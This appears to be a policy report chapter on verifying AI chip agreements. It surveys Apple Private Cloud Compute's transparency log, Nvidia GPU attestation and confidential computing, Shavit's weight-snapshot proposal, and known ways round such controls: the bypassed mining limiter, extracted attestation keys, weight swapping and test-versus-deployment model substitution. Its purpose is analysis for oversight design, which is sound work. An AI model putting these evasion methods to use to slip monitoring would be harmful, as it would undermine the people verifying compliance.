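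Within a month, Nvidia released a driver for developers that accidentally included internal code, which turned the limiter off in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* found copies on numerous other websites. Nobody had to forge a signature, because the driver came from Nvidia. A version counter like the one in secure boot could have blocked the driver only if the owner had first installed an update that raised the minimum version, and a miner would have had no reason to do that.

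Nvidia then put an updated limiter on almost all cards in the series. By August 2021 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, had a way to reach 70 per cent of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30 per cent to mine a second currency at the same time. In May 2022, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reported that NiceHash had restored full speed on the limited cards. The exceptions were two newer models, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* reported a 90 per cent unlock for those two models on 19 May.

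Owners had a large incentive to unlock their cards. At $180 a month per card, halving the speed of 1,000 cards would cost their owner $90,000 a month, and software that restored them to 70 per cent of full speed would reduce the loss to $54,000. Still, the limiter held back some of the cards' mining speed for much of fifteen months, and Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. A delay of that length could also matter in an AI agreement if chips with a repaired limiter replaced the old ones quickly enough.

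T-Rex exploited a weakness that better signatures would not have fixed. The limiter recognised one kind of calculation, so the card could still do others. If an AI chip slowed down only when it detected the training of a large model, owners could rewrite their training programs until the chip no longer recognised them. A chip that ran only approved work would avoid this problem, but someone would have to approve every legitimate program.

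### When the owner is a state

Microsoft's $600 threshold suited customers who wanted free games. Ten thousand H100 chips cost $300 million at the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues assume, and a state that wanted to misuse them could spend millions of dollars on breaking their security. According to 3mdeb, Microsoft also assumed that its attackers would not spend thousands of dollars on the tools that semiconductor manufacturers use to analyse chips. A verifier could not assume this of a state, which may have its own chip industry.

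Hobbyists usually publish what they find, and the maker can then repair the flaw or at least stop trusting the model. A state would keep its discovery secret, and hobbyists sometimes do too. *Fusee Gelee* reported that other groups appeared to have the Switch flaw already, and Gezine, a developer of PlayStation 5 jailbreaks, thought Hajhamid had published "too early". The years in the table are therefore upper limits, since someone may have broken any of these devices sooner.

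But a state would have to hide the work of altering its chips as well as the discovery of how to do it. If altering one chip took a technician two hours, 10,000 chips would take 20,000 hours, or about ten technicians working for a year, any of whom might talk. Microsoft cannot enter its customers' homes to look for altered consoles, but treaty inspectors could have the right to open a random sample of chips and look for signs of tampering. A physical attack acceptable to a hobbyist with one console could therefore be too risky for a state with a whole data centre.

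Inspectors would find it harder to detect an attack made only with software. Hajhamid's attack leaves no trace on the Switch 2 once the console is turned off, and a state could use a similar flaw on thousands of chips at once. The remedy is to fix the flaw and require every chip to prove that it runs the fixed software, but this works only after someone other than the state has found the flaw.

Console makers can persuade some owners to give up a jailbreak by banning modified consoles from online play, but a similar penalty would have little effect on a state, which can run a data centre without any connection to the chip's maker. The penalty in an agreement would have to be the loss of something the state still needed from outside, such as replacement chips.

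## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a public list of permitted software

In 2024 Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a cloud service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple promised that nobody except the user, not even its own staff, could read the requests, and that outsiders could check which software handled them. With PCC, the customer's phone checks a server that the maker controls. This reverses the usual roles, in which the maker checks a device in the customer's home, such as a games console.

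A messaging service can keep messages secret from its own servers because the servers only pass them on, but an AI model has to read a request to answer it. In *Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2024 post announcing the design, Apple therefore promised that each server uses the data only to answer the request, deletes it afterwards and gives administrators no way to see it.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices that sends requests to the cloud. On a Mac, proofreading ran locally, but even summarising a text used the cloud. The Mac did not show the user which requests it sent to the cloud, and it had no setting to keep all requests on the device.

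### The path of a request

A request passes through these stages:

1. The server starts through secure boot. It uses Apple's own chips, including a Secure Enclave like an iPhone's, and a reduced version of Apple's operating systems. It can run only code on a list that Apple has signed for that particular server, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running.
2. The server issues an attestation report with the hashes of its software and a public key. The matching private key cannot leave the server's Secure Enclave, so an impostor that copied the report could not decrypt anything sent to that key.
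3. The phone asks for available servers and receives a small selection. It checks that Apple has certified each one and that its software hashes appear in a public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, which sees the phone's internet address but not the contents. Apple's servers receive the contents without the address.
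5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. The server also changes the encryption key of its disk at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable.

The phone attaches a one-time token to its request to show that it may use the service. Apple signs the token with a blind signature, which lets it sign a message without seeing it. Apple can later confirm that the token is genuine but cannot tell which user received it. The system that assigns servers has no information identifying the user, so an attacker who controls one server cannot direct a chosen person's requests to it.

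### A log that can only grow

If Apple kept its list of permitted software on an ordinary web page, it could add an entry for software aimed at one victim and delete it the next day. An append-only log makes such a deletion detectable. The entries form a Merkle tree, and the operator signs the top hash each time the log grows. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes a similar log for the software on Google's phones and explains its two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry, just as a state could open the entry for one data centre. A consistency proof shows that the current log still contains everything in an earlier version.

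Suppose the log has four entries, L1 to L4, and a researcher saves its top hash:

T4 = H(H(L1 || L2) || H(L3 || L4))

Apple then adds two releases, L5 and L6. The new top hash is

T6 = H(T4 || C), where C = H(L5 || L6)

The researcher asks for C, computes H(T4 || C) and compares the result with T6. If Apple had removed or changed any of the first four entries, the two values would differ.

If a government ordered Apple to copy one person's requests, Apple would need modified server software to do it. The person's phone sends data only to servers running software listed in the log, so Apple would have to add the modified version, and anyone could see the extra entry. Apple has promised to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days. The modified version could run for up to that long before outsiders could examine it, but Apple could not remove its entry from the log.

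A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the public and one for the victim. Both could grow from the same T4, and each would pass its own consistency proof. Someone has to compare the top hashes to discover the difference. OSS NA's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), slides from an open-source software conference, recommends having independent organisations, called witnesses, check each new top hash to prevent such split views. Apple forbids conflicting views in the web certificate logs that its devices accept. For PCC, Dittmar and colleagues note that users can review the transparency records on their own devices. Users could compare these records with the public log.

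### What researchers can examine

*Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the material Apple released in October 2024. Researchers can download the software images and run them in a virtual research environment on a Mac, with small changes to the start-up process and the operating system's kernel. Apple also published source code, under a restrictive licence, for some important components, including the code that creates and checks attestation reports and the code that filters the records leaving a server.

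Apple offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs an attacker's code with any privileges, and up to $250,000 for one that exposes users' request data. Running code that the attestation report does not cover could earn $100,000.

These measures support three separate claims:

- The software on the servers matches an entry in the log.
- The software in the log is the software that researchers examined.
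- That software does what Apple promises.

Attestation is the evidence that the servers match the log, and a flaw reported in August 2026 shows how it can fail. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found an error in a start-up check that let him write files with the highest privileges. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) adds that he could redirect the server's operating data to himself. Selmanaj worked in the research environment, and the data described AI requests without including the prompts. But the altered server produced the same attestation report as an untouched one, so the change must have been outside the part of the system that the hashes covered. Nothing in the report would have caused a phone to refuse the altered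 server. Apple has since fixed the flaw.

### Reproducible builds

A researcher can easily check a downloaded software image against the log by hashing it. Understanding the image is much harder because it consists of machine code. Dittmar and colleagues add that Apple removed the symbols, the names that programmers give to parts of a program. Source code is easier to audit because programmers write it for people to read, as deeglaze points out in *Transparency has value*. But the log contains hashes of the compiled software, so an auditor needs proof that the compiled software came from that source code.

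A reproducible build provides this proof. Two people who compile the same source code normally get slightly different files, and so different hashes, because the compiler may include the time, folder names or details of the computer. To make a build reproducible, the developer fixes the versions of all the tools and removes these variations. Anyone can then compile the source, hash the result and look for that hash in the log. Auditors also have to check the compiler, because an altered compiler could insert the same hidden code for everyone.

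Apple's builds are not reproducible, and it has published only part of the source. Dittmar and colleagues found that the servers did not behave entirely as Apple's documents and code suggested. One-time tokens worked between two and five times. The servers also accepted a second, longer-lived token after the researchers overwrote its signature, although the published code includes a check for it. Apple may have turned the check off through a setting, so the servers could still be running the published code. Neither fault let an outsider read requests or use the service without a valid one-time token.

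### Software that passes every check and keeps the data

Even with complete source code, someone would still have to judge whether the software keeps Apple's promises. In September 2026 Apple announced a new use for PCC, Apple Reference Image, which certifies that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The camera sensor signs the raw image, and a PCC server checks the signature and turns the image into an ordinary JPEG, so the server's software has to read the raw pixels. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) asked whether attestation and the log could show that the software did not also learn from those pixels.

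The researchers built a small imitation of the service with two server programs. Both returned a processed photograph, but the second also ran one step of AI training and kept part of the gradient, the numbers a training program uses to adjust a model. They put the hashes of both programs in the log. Across 27 photographs, both programs passed the client's checks and returned identical JPEGs. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the client rejected it, which showed that the checks were working.

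The stored gradient was enough to recover a reduced copy of each photograph. A neuron in the first layer of the model multiplies the pixel values x by weights w and adds a number b:

z = w · x + b

If E is the model's error, the gradients for w and b are

∂E/∂w = (∂E/∂z) x and ∂E/∂b = ∂E/∂z

Dividing the first by the second gives x, the original pixels, as long as the second is not zero. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, or 48 kilobytes at four bytes each. The recovered images matched the inputs apart from rounding errors. In repeated runs, the second program's median response was at most 2.1 milliseconds slower.

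The checks had to accept both programs because the researchers had approved both. A reviewer who read the second program would have noticed the training step. On a real PCC server, the stored file would also become unreadable at the next restart, unless approved software had already sent it elsewhere. Husain and Nguyen say they have no evidence that Apple trains on these photographs. They recommend giving the image software no permanent storage and no outgoing connections except those that independent reviewers have audited. Reviewers could then check a short list of permissions, which is easier than working out everything a large program might do with a photograph.

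AI models add another difficulty because their behaviour depends on their weights as well as their code. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes an attack by the security firm's researchers that swaps a model's weights as the model loads. Apple says it protects the model files on its servers against changes in the same way as the code. But the research environment supplies only demonstration models, so Dittmar and colleagues had to repeat selected questions and compare the answers to check whether the real model had changed between December 2025 and early March 2026. The answers stayed the same.

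*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) distinguishes between review by the company, by an outside organisation, and by the wider community. Apple opened its compiled software to community review, but no comparable public review covers the production models or the hardware.

### What users still have to trust Apple for

Apple designed the chips that sign the attestation reports and issues the chips' certificates, so it could certify an imitation server. Someone who extracted a genuine server's attestation key could also forge reports.

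Apple therefore takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, seals each server and activates a switch that detects if the server is opened. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process.

The accounting firm EY (2026) examined how servers get their certificates. Each server must pass five checks, including a comparison of its software with the log. Members of three Apple teams must take part in issuing the certificates, and the signing keys stay in offline hardware. EY concluded that these controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. It did not assess the AI service, or the physical security that Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide at some data centres.

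Apple commissioned the examination. Requiring three teams protects users against a dishonest employee, but all three work for Apple and could receive the same order from its management.

### Google's models and Nvidia's chips

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to other companies' hardware. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple's newest models, on its devices and in the cloud, use technology behind Google's Gemini models. The most demanding tasks now run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia graphics processors and Intel processors with TDX, a feature that shields a virtual machine from the server's operator. The system also uses Google's Titan security chip. PCC still runs on Apple's own chips too, and Apple alone approves the software in both places.

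Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Attestation for any component that could leak users' data depends on roots of trust from at least two independent companies, so a forger would have to defeat more than one. But users now rely on chips and firmware from more companies, and a flaw in them could leak data even if every attestation report was genuine. Apple planned to introduce the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview. The period EY examined ended before Apple announced the extension.

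The software has grown too. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, lists new sections in Apple's security guide on image generation, speech, home security videos and an agent that keeps a limited amount of data between requests. A server can now check another server's attestation for the phone, so the phone depends on the first server to check correctly.

### Similar services from Google and Meta

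Google and Meta have built comparable services for consumers, called Private AI Compute and Private Processing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google plans to store memory on its servers so that an assistant can continue a task on another device. In Apple's original design, servers kept nothing after answering, whereas Google's users would have to trust the protection of stored data over a long period. According to Meta statements quoted by sysdesign-wiki, the client in Private Processing compares the server's hashes with a ledger kept by a third party, and Meta promised to publish the software image. An outside ledger makes it harder for the operator to show one user a false list, provided that the third party is independent.

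### A log of approved firmware for AI chips

An agreement on AI chips could use a public log in a similar way. The log would list each firmware release that both sides had approved, and the verifier would check the hashes reported by the chips against it. A prover worried about spying software could see every release that the verifier had approved, and the verifier could see whether the vendor had made an exception for one data centre. Each state could act as a witness to ensure that both saw the same log. The log would only need to contain hashes, so the vendor could show the code to reviewers from both sides without publishing it. Apple's hardware ledger could serve as a model for a declared inventory of chips.

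In Apple's system, the phone can withhold a request from a server that fails the checks. A verifier would lack this advantage, because a state's data centre already has its own data and models, and a failed check would not by itself stop the chips from working. PCC should also delete the data it has processed, while a verifier may want chips to keep records of their work.

The larger difference is that PCC users already trust Apple to make the phone, its operating system and the software that checks the servers. If Apple wanted to read their prompts, it could do so on the phone before encrypting them. A rival state does not trust the maker in this way. The additional roots of trust in Google's data centres come from separate companies, but those companies are all American, which would do little to reassure China. Rival states would need something closer to Simmons's scheme for seismometers.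 Every server would contain a root of trust from each side, and a report would be valid only if both had signed it.

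## Nvidia's data-centre chips: attestation and confidential computing

Nvidia makes many of the chips that train and run large AI models. For commercial reasons, it has built attestation into them since the H100, introduced in 2022. Companies encrypt data on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. A bank or an AI developer that rents chips in the cloud therefore has to trust the operator not to look at its data. Confidential computing reduces that need for trust. It is a set of hardware features that shield a running program from the machine's operator and attest to what the program is. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), early versions covered only a server's main processor and its memory. Nvidia extended the protection to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, as language models moved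 more of the computation there.

### What an H100 can prove

An H100 cannot offer this protection alone. It needs a main processor that can run a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the operator cannot read. Intel processors do this with TDX and AMD processors with a similar feature called SEV-SNP. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from Nvidia, describe a process that goes roughly as follows:

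1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into the GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, secure boot accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The hardware then prevents anyone from changing the firmware until the next reset.
3. The main processor starts the protected virtual machine and measures its software.
4. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret key with the GPU's firmware. The two encrypt everything they send each other.
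5. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. The verifier checks this report, together with the main processor's, against reference values for approved versions.
6. If the reports pass, the GPU accepts programs, and the customer can send the key that decrypts its model.

The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, because it passes through ordinary memory that the operator can read. Each message also carries a tag that reveals any alteration. Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the GPU rejects any message that the operator records and sends again.

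In this mode the GPU also turns off its performance counters, which record how much work it does, because they could reveal what a customer is running. This makes limits on AI training harder to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals to use the H100's counters to measure how much computation goes into training a model. Nvidia's developer mode keeps the encryption and turns the counters back on, but they could then reveal what the customer is running.

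Confidential computing protects a customer from the operator of the chips. Under an agreement on AI chips, the prover would probably be both customer and operator, so it could run its own software in the virtual machine and hide its work from everyone else. The verifier would benefit only if the virtual machine started with software that the verifier had approved and that recorded what ran afterwards. Proposals for certificates covering every workload would require this. The agreement would also have to make confidential computing compulsory, because the chips' owner can leave it off.

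### From one chip to a rack

The H100's protection originally covered only one GPU per virtual machine, too few for the largest models. Nvidia then added a mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 chips. According to Nvidia, attestation in this mode covers the eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, but the GPUs exchange data unencrypted to save time. Someone able to tap those connections could read the data.

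Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the connections between up to eight GPUs. These connections have their own encryption hardware and so run at almost full speed, according to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on Nvidia's developer forum. The software came later than the chips, so customers who tried to protect eight GPUs together had to wait for a new driver. In April 2026 Ansari still described protection across several GPUs as missing, although Nvidia's white paper had documented it in August 2025.

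The Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts the connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. Nvidia now says it is in full production. A training run on 10,000 GPUs would still occupy about 139 racks, so a verifier would need a report from each rack and evidence that the racks exchanged data only with each other.

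Nvidia also makes the main processors in these racks, so a verifier no longer has to trust Intel or AMD as well, but one company then vouches for the entire machine. For its service in Google's data centres, Apple instead made attestation depend on at least two independent companies.

The protection slows processing somewhat. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports tests on a Blackwell Ultra server running Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. The protection reduced output by an average of 3.9 per cent, with losses ranging from 1.0 to 7.5 per cent depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. Only two of the 14 settings tested reached the 98 per cent of normal performance that Nvidia advertises. The unprotected server ran without an option that can speed up communication between chips, so the loss compared with a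 fully tuned server may be larger.

For an owner of 10,000 chips, the average loss would be equivalent to losing about 390 of them. That is probably tolerable if both sides want the agreement. But Nvidia's test measured only how fast the server answered requests, and training requires the chips to exchange much more data.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

Suppose a state has agreed to let a rival test its AI models before it deploys them. It could submit a harmless model for the test and deploy another. The GPU's report would not expose the switch, because it covers firmware and settings and treats a model's weights as ordinary data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using protected hardware to show that the code and weights in the test are the same as those in deployment. With hashes, this could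 work as follows:

1. The developer sends its encrypted weights to a protected virtual machine running a program that both sides have approved.
2. The program decrypts the weights, hashes them and runs the test. It then writes a short statement containing the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score.
3. The virtual machine includes the hash of this statement in its attestation report. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, note that an Intel TDX report has a 64-byte field for data of the virtual machine's choice. That is enough for a 32-byte challenge from the verifier and a 32-byte hash.
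4. In deployment, the program that serves the model hashes the weights as it loads them and reports the result in the same way. The verifier compares this hash with the one from the test.

Hashing would not delay deployment much. One processor core can hash one or two gigabytes per second, so a terabyte of weights takes roughly 8 to 17 minutes. A server could shorten this by splitting the weights into blocks, hashing them on many cores at once and combining the results in a Merkle tree.

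Requiring an exact hash match may be too strict for normal use, because developers often compress a model before deployment by storing each weight with fewer digits. The compressed model behaves much like the original but has a different hash. The developer could submit both versions for testing, or compress the model with an approved program that reports the hashes before and after. Identical weights can also behave differently with different instructions, tools or safety filters, so the verifier would want hashes of those too.

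*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) applies the idea to commercial AI. An auditor and a developer would load the test and the model into protected hardware, run the test there and publish the signed result in a public registry. A user could then check that the model answering their questions is one that passed. The developer would not have to show its weights to anyone, and the auditor would share its test only with regulators.

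A rival that obtained a powerful model's weights could copy the model, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass. Questions about biological weapons may also be dangerous to circulate. The two sides therefore have to agree on what may leave the virtual machine. The score on a 100-question test has 101 possible values, so it can carry less than 7 bits of hidden information. A full transcript of the answers could carry far more, including pieces of the weights or the questions.

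### A pilot with Anthropic and the UK government

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report a small trial of such a test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Trask and colleagues believe it was the first practical use of the H100's protection for an AI evaluation between two organisations.

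Both sides used public substitutes for their secrets. GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for an unreleased Anthropic model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, for the institute's confidential tests. The computation ran on an H100 and an AMD processor with SEV-SNP in Microsoft's cloud.

Each organisation kept its material on its own server and published a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test program. Both organisations reviewed the program, checked the attestation of the protected machine and signed their approval. They then sent the real model and questions to the machine over encrypted connections. The program ran, and only the researcher received the result. The machine then shut down and erased the remaining data.

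The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Some participants found the technical detail excessive and asked for something simpler, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

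The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a program and run it without exchanging the files. It was much easier than a real evaluation, in which reviewers might have to check thousands of lines of a rival's code. The researcher could also see GPT-2's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which an AI company would want to keep secret in a new model. Trask and colleagues list hiding the architecture as future work. They also want to study whether the timing of messages between GPUs could leak secrets when a test needs many chips.

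### The 2025 finding and the makers' replies

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed that they could extract attestation keys from fully updated servers, using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. They could then pass Nvidia's GPU attestation while running work without the protection of confidential computing.

The cost is trivial for a state, and a false report made with one of these keys would carry a valid signature and certificate.

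Intel responded to the research in *TEE.fail* (2025) by saying that it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In its white paper, published two months earlier, Nvidia promised protection against "basic physical attacks" but excluded "sophisticated" ones. It is hard to call this attack sophisticated, since it needs less than $1,000 of equipment.

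The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the makers' defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). He argues that this hardware is supposed to guard against physical access, since its purpose is to protect data from whoever runs the machine. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, takes a more modest view of its purpose. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Glaze as saying that the technology makes it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. Glaze adds that a company would not order its staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business.

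Both positions are reasonable for cloud customers. For a treaty verifier, Schneier's objection matters more, because a state that wanted to cheat would have the machines and staff to do it.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the cryptocurrency company Ritual, says that no update can repair the weakness in existing hardware. Makers sometimes do more than their stated scope requires. For example, AMD released mitigations in December 2025 for a different flaw that also depends on physical access, which it describes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

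Another attack found in 2026 requires no physical access, so guards, locks and seals on the servers would not have prevented it. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers acting as a malicious cloud operator overcame SEV-SNP on AMD servers. They could read and change the protected memory and forge attestation reports, and the attack worked every time.

### Proving whose data centre it is

In their replies, the makers leave physical security to the data centre, so a customer needs to know which data centre is running its work. An ordinary attestation report does not identify the data centre, so a genuine processor in a basement can produce the same report as one in a guarded building.

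Rezabek and colleagues address this by combining a report from the processor, certified by the processor's maker, with a report from a TPM (the kind of security chip that PCs use for measured boot), certified by the cloud provider. Both reports record the software that the virtual machine started, and the verifier checks that they agree and come from the same physical machine. The researchers built a version on Google Cloud with Intel processors.

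Google has since introduced a simpler check, a public registry in which anyone can look up whether an Intel processor's unique identifier belongs to one of Google's machines. Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research company, explains that each processor's certificate includes this identifier. Intel has also published a standard way for any operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the Ritual engineer wrote that the software for this had not yet been released. These checks identify the operator, whereas methods for checking which country an exported chip is in mostly rely on signal delays.

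Rezabek and colleagues assume that the data centre is a disinterested third party that both the customer and the service trust. They argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This assumption fails under an agreement on AI chips, because the state proving its compliance owns the data centre or can give orders to the company that does. A certificate from the operator would show only that the party under suspicion controls the chips, which the verifier already knew.

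Moving the chips to a large commercial cloud might not help. The Ritual engineer points out that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. A Chinese verifier could not regard an American cloud provider as neutral, and an American verifier would have the same doubts about a Chinese provider.

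The verifier therefore needs its own evidence that nobody has interfered with the servers. Ansari recommends a tamper-evident standard, like the one nuclear inspectors use, instead of trying to make chips tamper-proof. Seals and cameras suit stored plutonium, which can stay untouched for years, but technicians have to open servers to repair them. At eight chips per server, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. If one in twenty needed opening each year, inspectors would have to supervise about 60 repairs, or slightly more than one a week. That seems manageable for one data centre, although the inspectors would also have to check the replacement parts.

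Confidential tests are easier to protect against stolen attestation keys than the check that the deployed model is the one tested. A test needs relatively few chips for a short time, so the two sides could run it in a small data centre that they guard together. The deployed model would still run on the prover's own servers, where the prover could use stolen keys to report the tested model's hash while running another model. The verifier could send the deployed service some of the test questions and compare the answers, but a prover that recognised the questions could pass them to the tested model.

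### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Even on a sealed server, the verifier relies on a root of trust that Nvidia, Intel or AMD designed and that outsiders cannot fully inspect. Two projects have published open designs for roots of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra in 2022 as a component to build into data-centre chips. OpenTitan, which Google started in 2019 and the British non-profit lowRISC manages, is available as a separate security chip or as part of a larger one. Nuvoton began producing OpenTitan chips in 2025, initially for Google's Chromebook laptops.

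Both designs are still only candidates in proposals for AI agreements. Ansari reports that researchers who want to put a supervising processor beside each AI chip recommend one or the other, so that the public can audit it. Nvidia's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell describes the company's own root of trust and mentions neither design. Baker and colleagues call for thoroughly vetted open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, and want the makers of leading AI chips to adopt them.

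An open design would make it harder to hide a back door in the plans, but it would not by itself prevent the 2025 attack, which depended on physical access to the server. The verifier would also have to check that the factory followed the published design. A reproducible build provides this check for software, but for a chip someone has to scan the finished circuits and compare them with the design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. A root of trust is far smaller than a whole H100, which has 80 billion transistors, so inspectors could examine it more thoroughly. They would still need to show that nothing in the rest of the chip could bypass it.

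## Hashed snapshots of model weights: Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring training

An attestation report from an Nvidia chip identifies the firmware and settings with which the chip started, but not the model it went on to train. An agreement to limit training needs a record of the model as well. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how hash commitments and secure boot could together provide one, and was the first to work out the combination in detail for AI chips. (Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2022.)

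Under the proposal, signed firmware on every AI chip would occasionally copy the model weights in the chip's memory and hash them. The chip's owner would keep the copy, and the chip would keep the hash. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask the owner for the training transcript behind each one. The transcript consists of the data, settings and intermediate weights from the training run. Governments would also track AI chips from the factory onward, so that owners could not train on chips the inspectors do not know about.

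### What the chip records

The weights of a large model do not fit into the memory of one chip, so developers divide them into shards and put one on each chip. A shard consists of millions or billions of numbers, which the chip updates after every training step. At any moment, each chip therefore holds part of the model as trained so far.

In Shavit's design, the firmware takes a snapshot in four steps:

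1. At a random moment, it interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. It sends a copy of the shard, ω, to the server's main processor, which saves it in the owner's own storage.
3. It computes the hash h = H(ω).
4. It writes h into memory on the chip that only the firmware can change. Alternatively, it signs h with the chip's private key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The chip then resumes work only after the server has acknowledged receipt.

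The hash commits the owner to ω. Unlike a commitment to a chip count, it needs no added random value, since nobody can guess a billion unpublished weights. Models with public weights are an exception, because a verifier could hash their shards in advance and recognise them on the chip.

Snapshots must be taken at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could move a harmless model into memory just before each one and move the real model back afterwards. Shavit gives every clock cycle the same small chance of triggering a snapshot. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it takes none in t days is e^(−ft). At Shavit's example rate of one snapshot every ten days, a chip has a 5 per cent chance of taking none in a month.

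A year of hashes at this rate takes up little more than a kilobyte per chip, but the pauses could waste a lot of time. Chips that train a model together work in step, so when one freezes, the others may have to wait. A run on 4,000 chips would have about 400 pauses a day. If each lasted two seconds, the run would lose 13 minutes a day, or just under 1 per cent. A run on 100,000 chips would have 10,000 pauses a day and lose five and a half hours. The verifier could make snapshots less frequent, since a run of that size leaves evidence on many chips, but smaller runs would then be harder to catch. Shavit also considers having a central server order snapshots on many chips at once, but the owner might see the order arrive and swap the weights before passing it on.

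The firmware also needs the weights' location in memory, which varies between training programs. The owner could state the location, and the firmware could save the compiled program with the snapshot so that inspectors could check the statement later. A stricter option is for the chip to run only training programs that have been checked and signed by a server the verifier trusts.

### Signed firmware and random inspections

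An owner who could install other firmware would choose a version that takes no snapshots. Secure boot prevents this as long as the chip's maker signs only firmware that takes snapshots. Chips already in use have older firmware with valid signatures and no snapshot function, so they also need a version counter that stops the owner from reinstalling it after an update. But an owner could still train for months on the old firmware and install the new version the day before an inspection. Shavit therefore wants each chip to prove by remote attestation, well before any inspection, that it has been updated. Shavit cites Nvidia's mining limiter as a precedent for limits enforced by firmware, though Nvidia accidentally disabled it with one of its own drivers.

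Shavit does not expect these features to stop a state, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat both its signature checks and its attestation. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide. The chips therefore need to be tamper-evident, and inspectors need to look at some of them. An inspector confirms the chip's serial number, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold it, then reads the hashes and examines the chip and its packaging for damage. Owners who do not want foreign inspectors in their data centres could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

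The owner of 4,000 chips would have to alter every one to hide a training run on them, because inspectors could select any of them. Inspections would not reveal an attack made only with software, like Hajhamid's on the Switch 2.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates the smallest number of chips, s, that inspectors must examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (R / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

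The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the chance of detection that the verifier wants.
- R is the size of the training run in FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up the work).
- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
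- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days.

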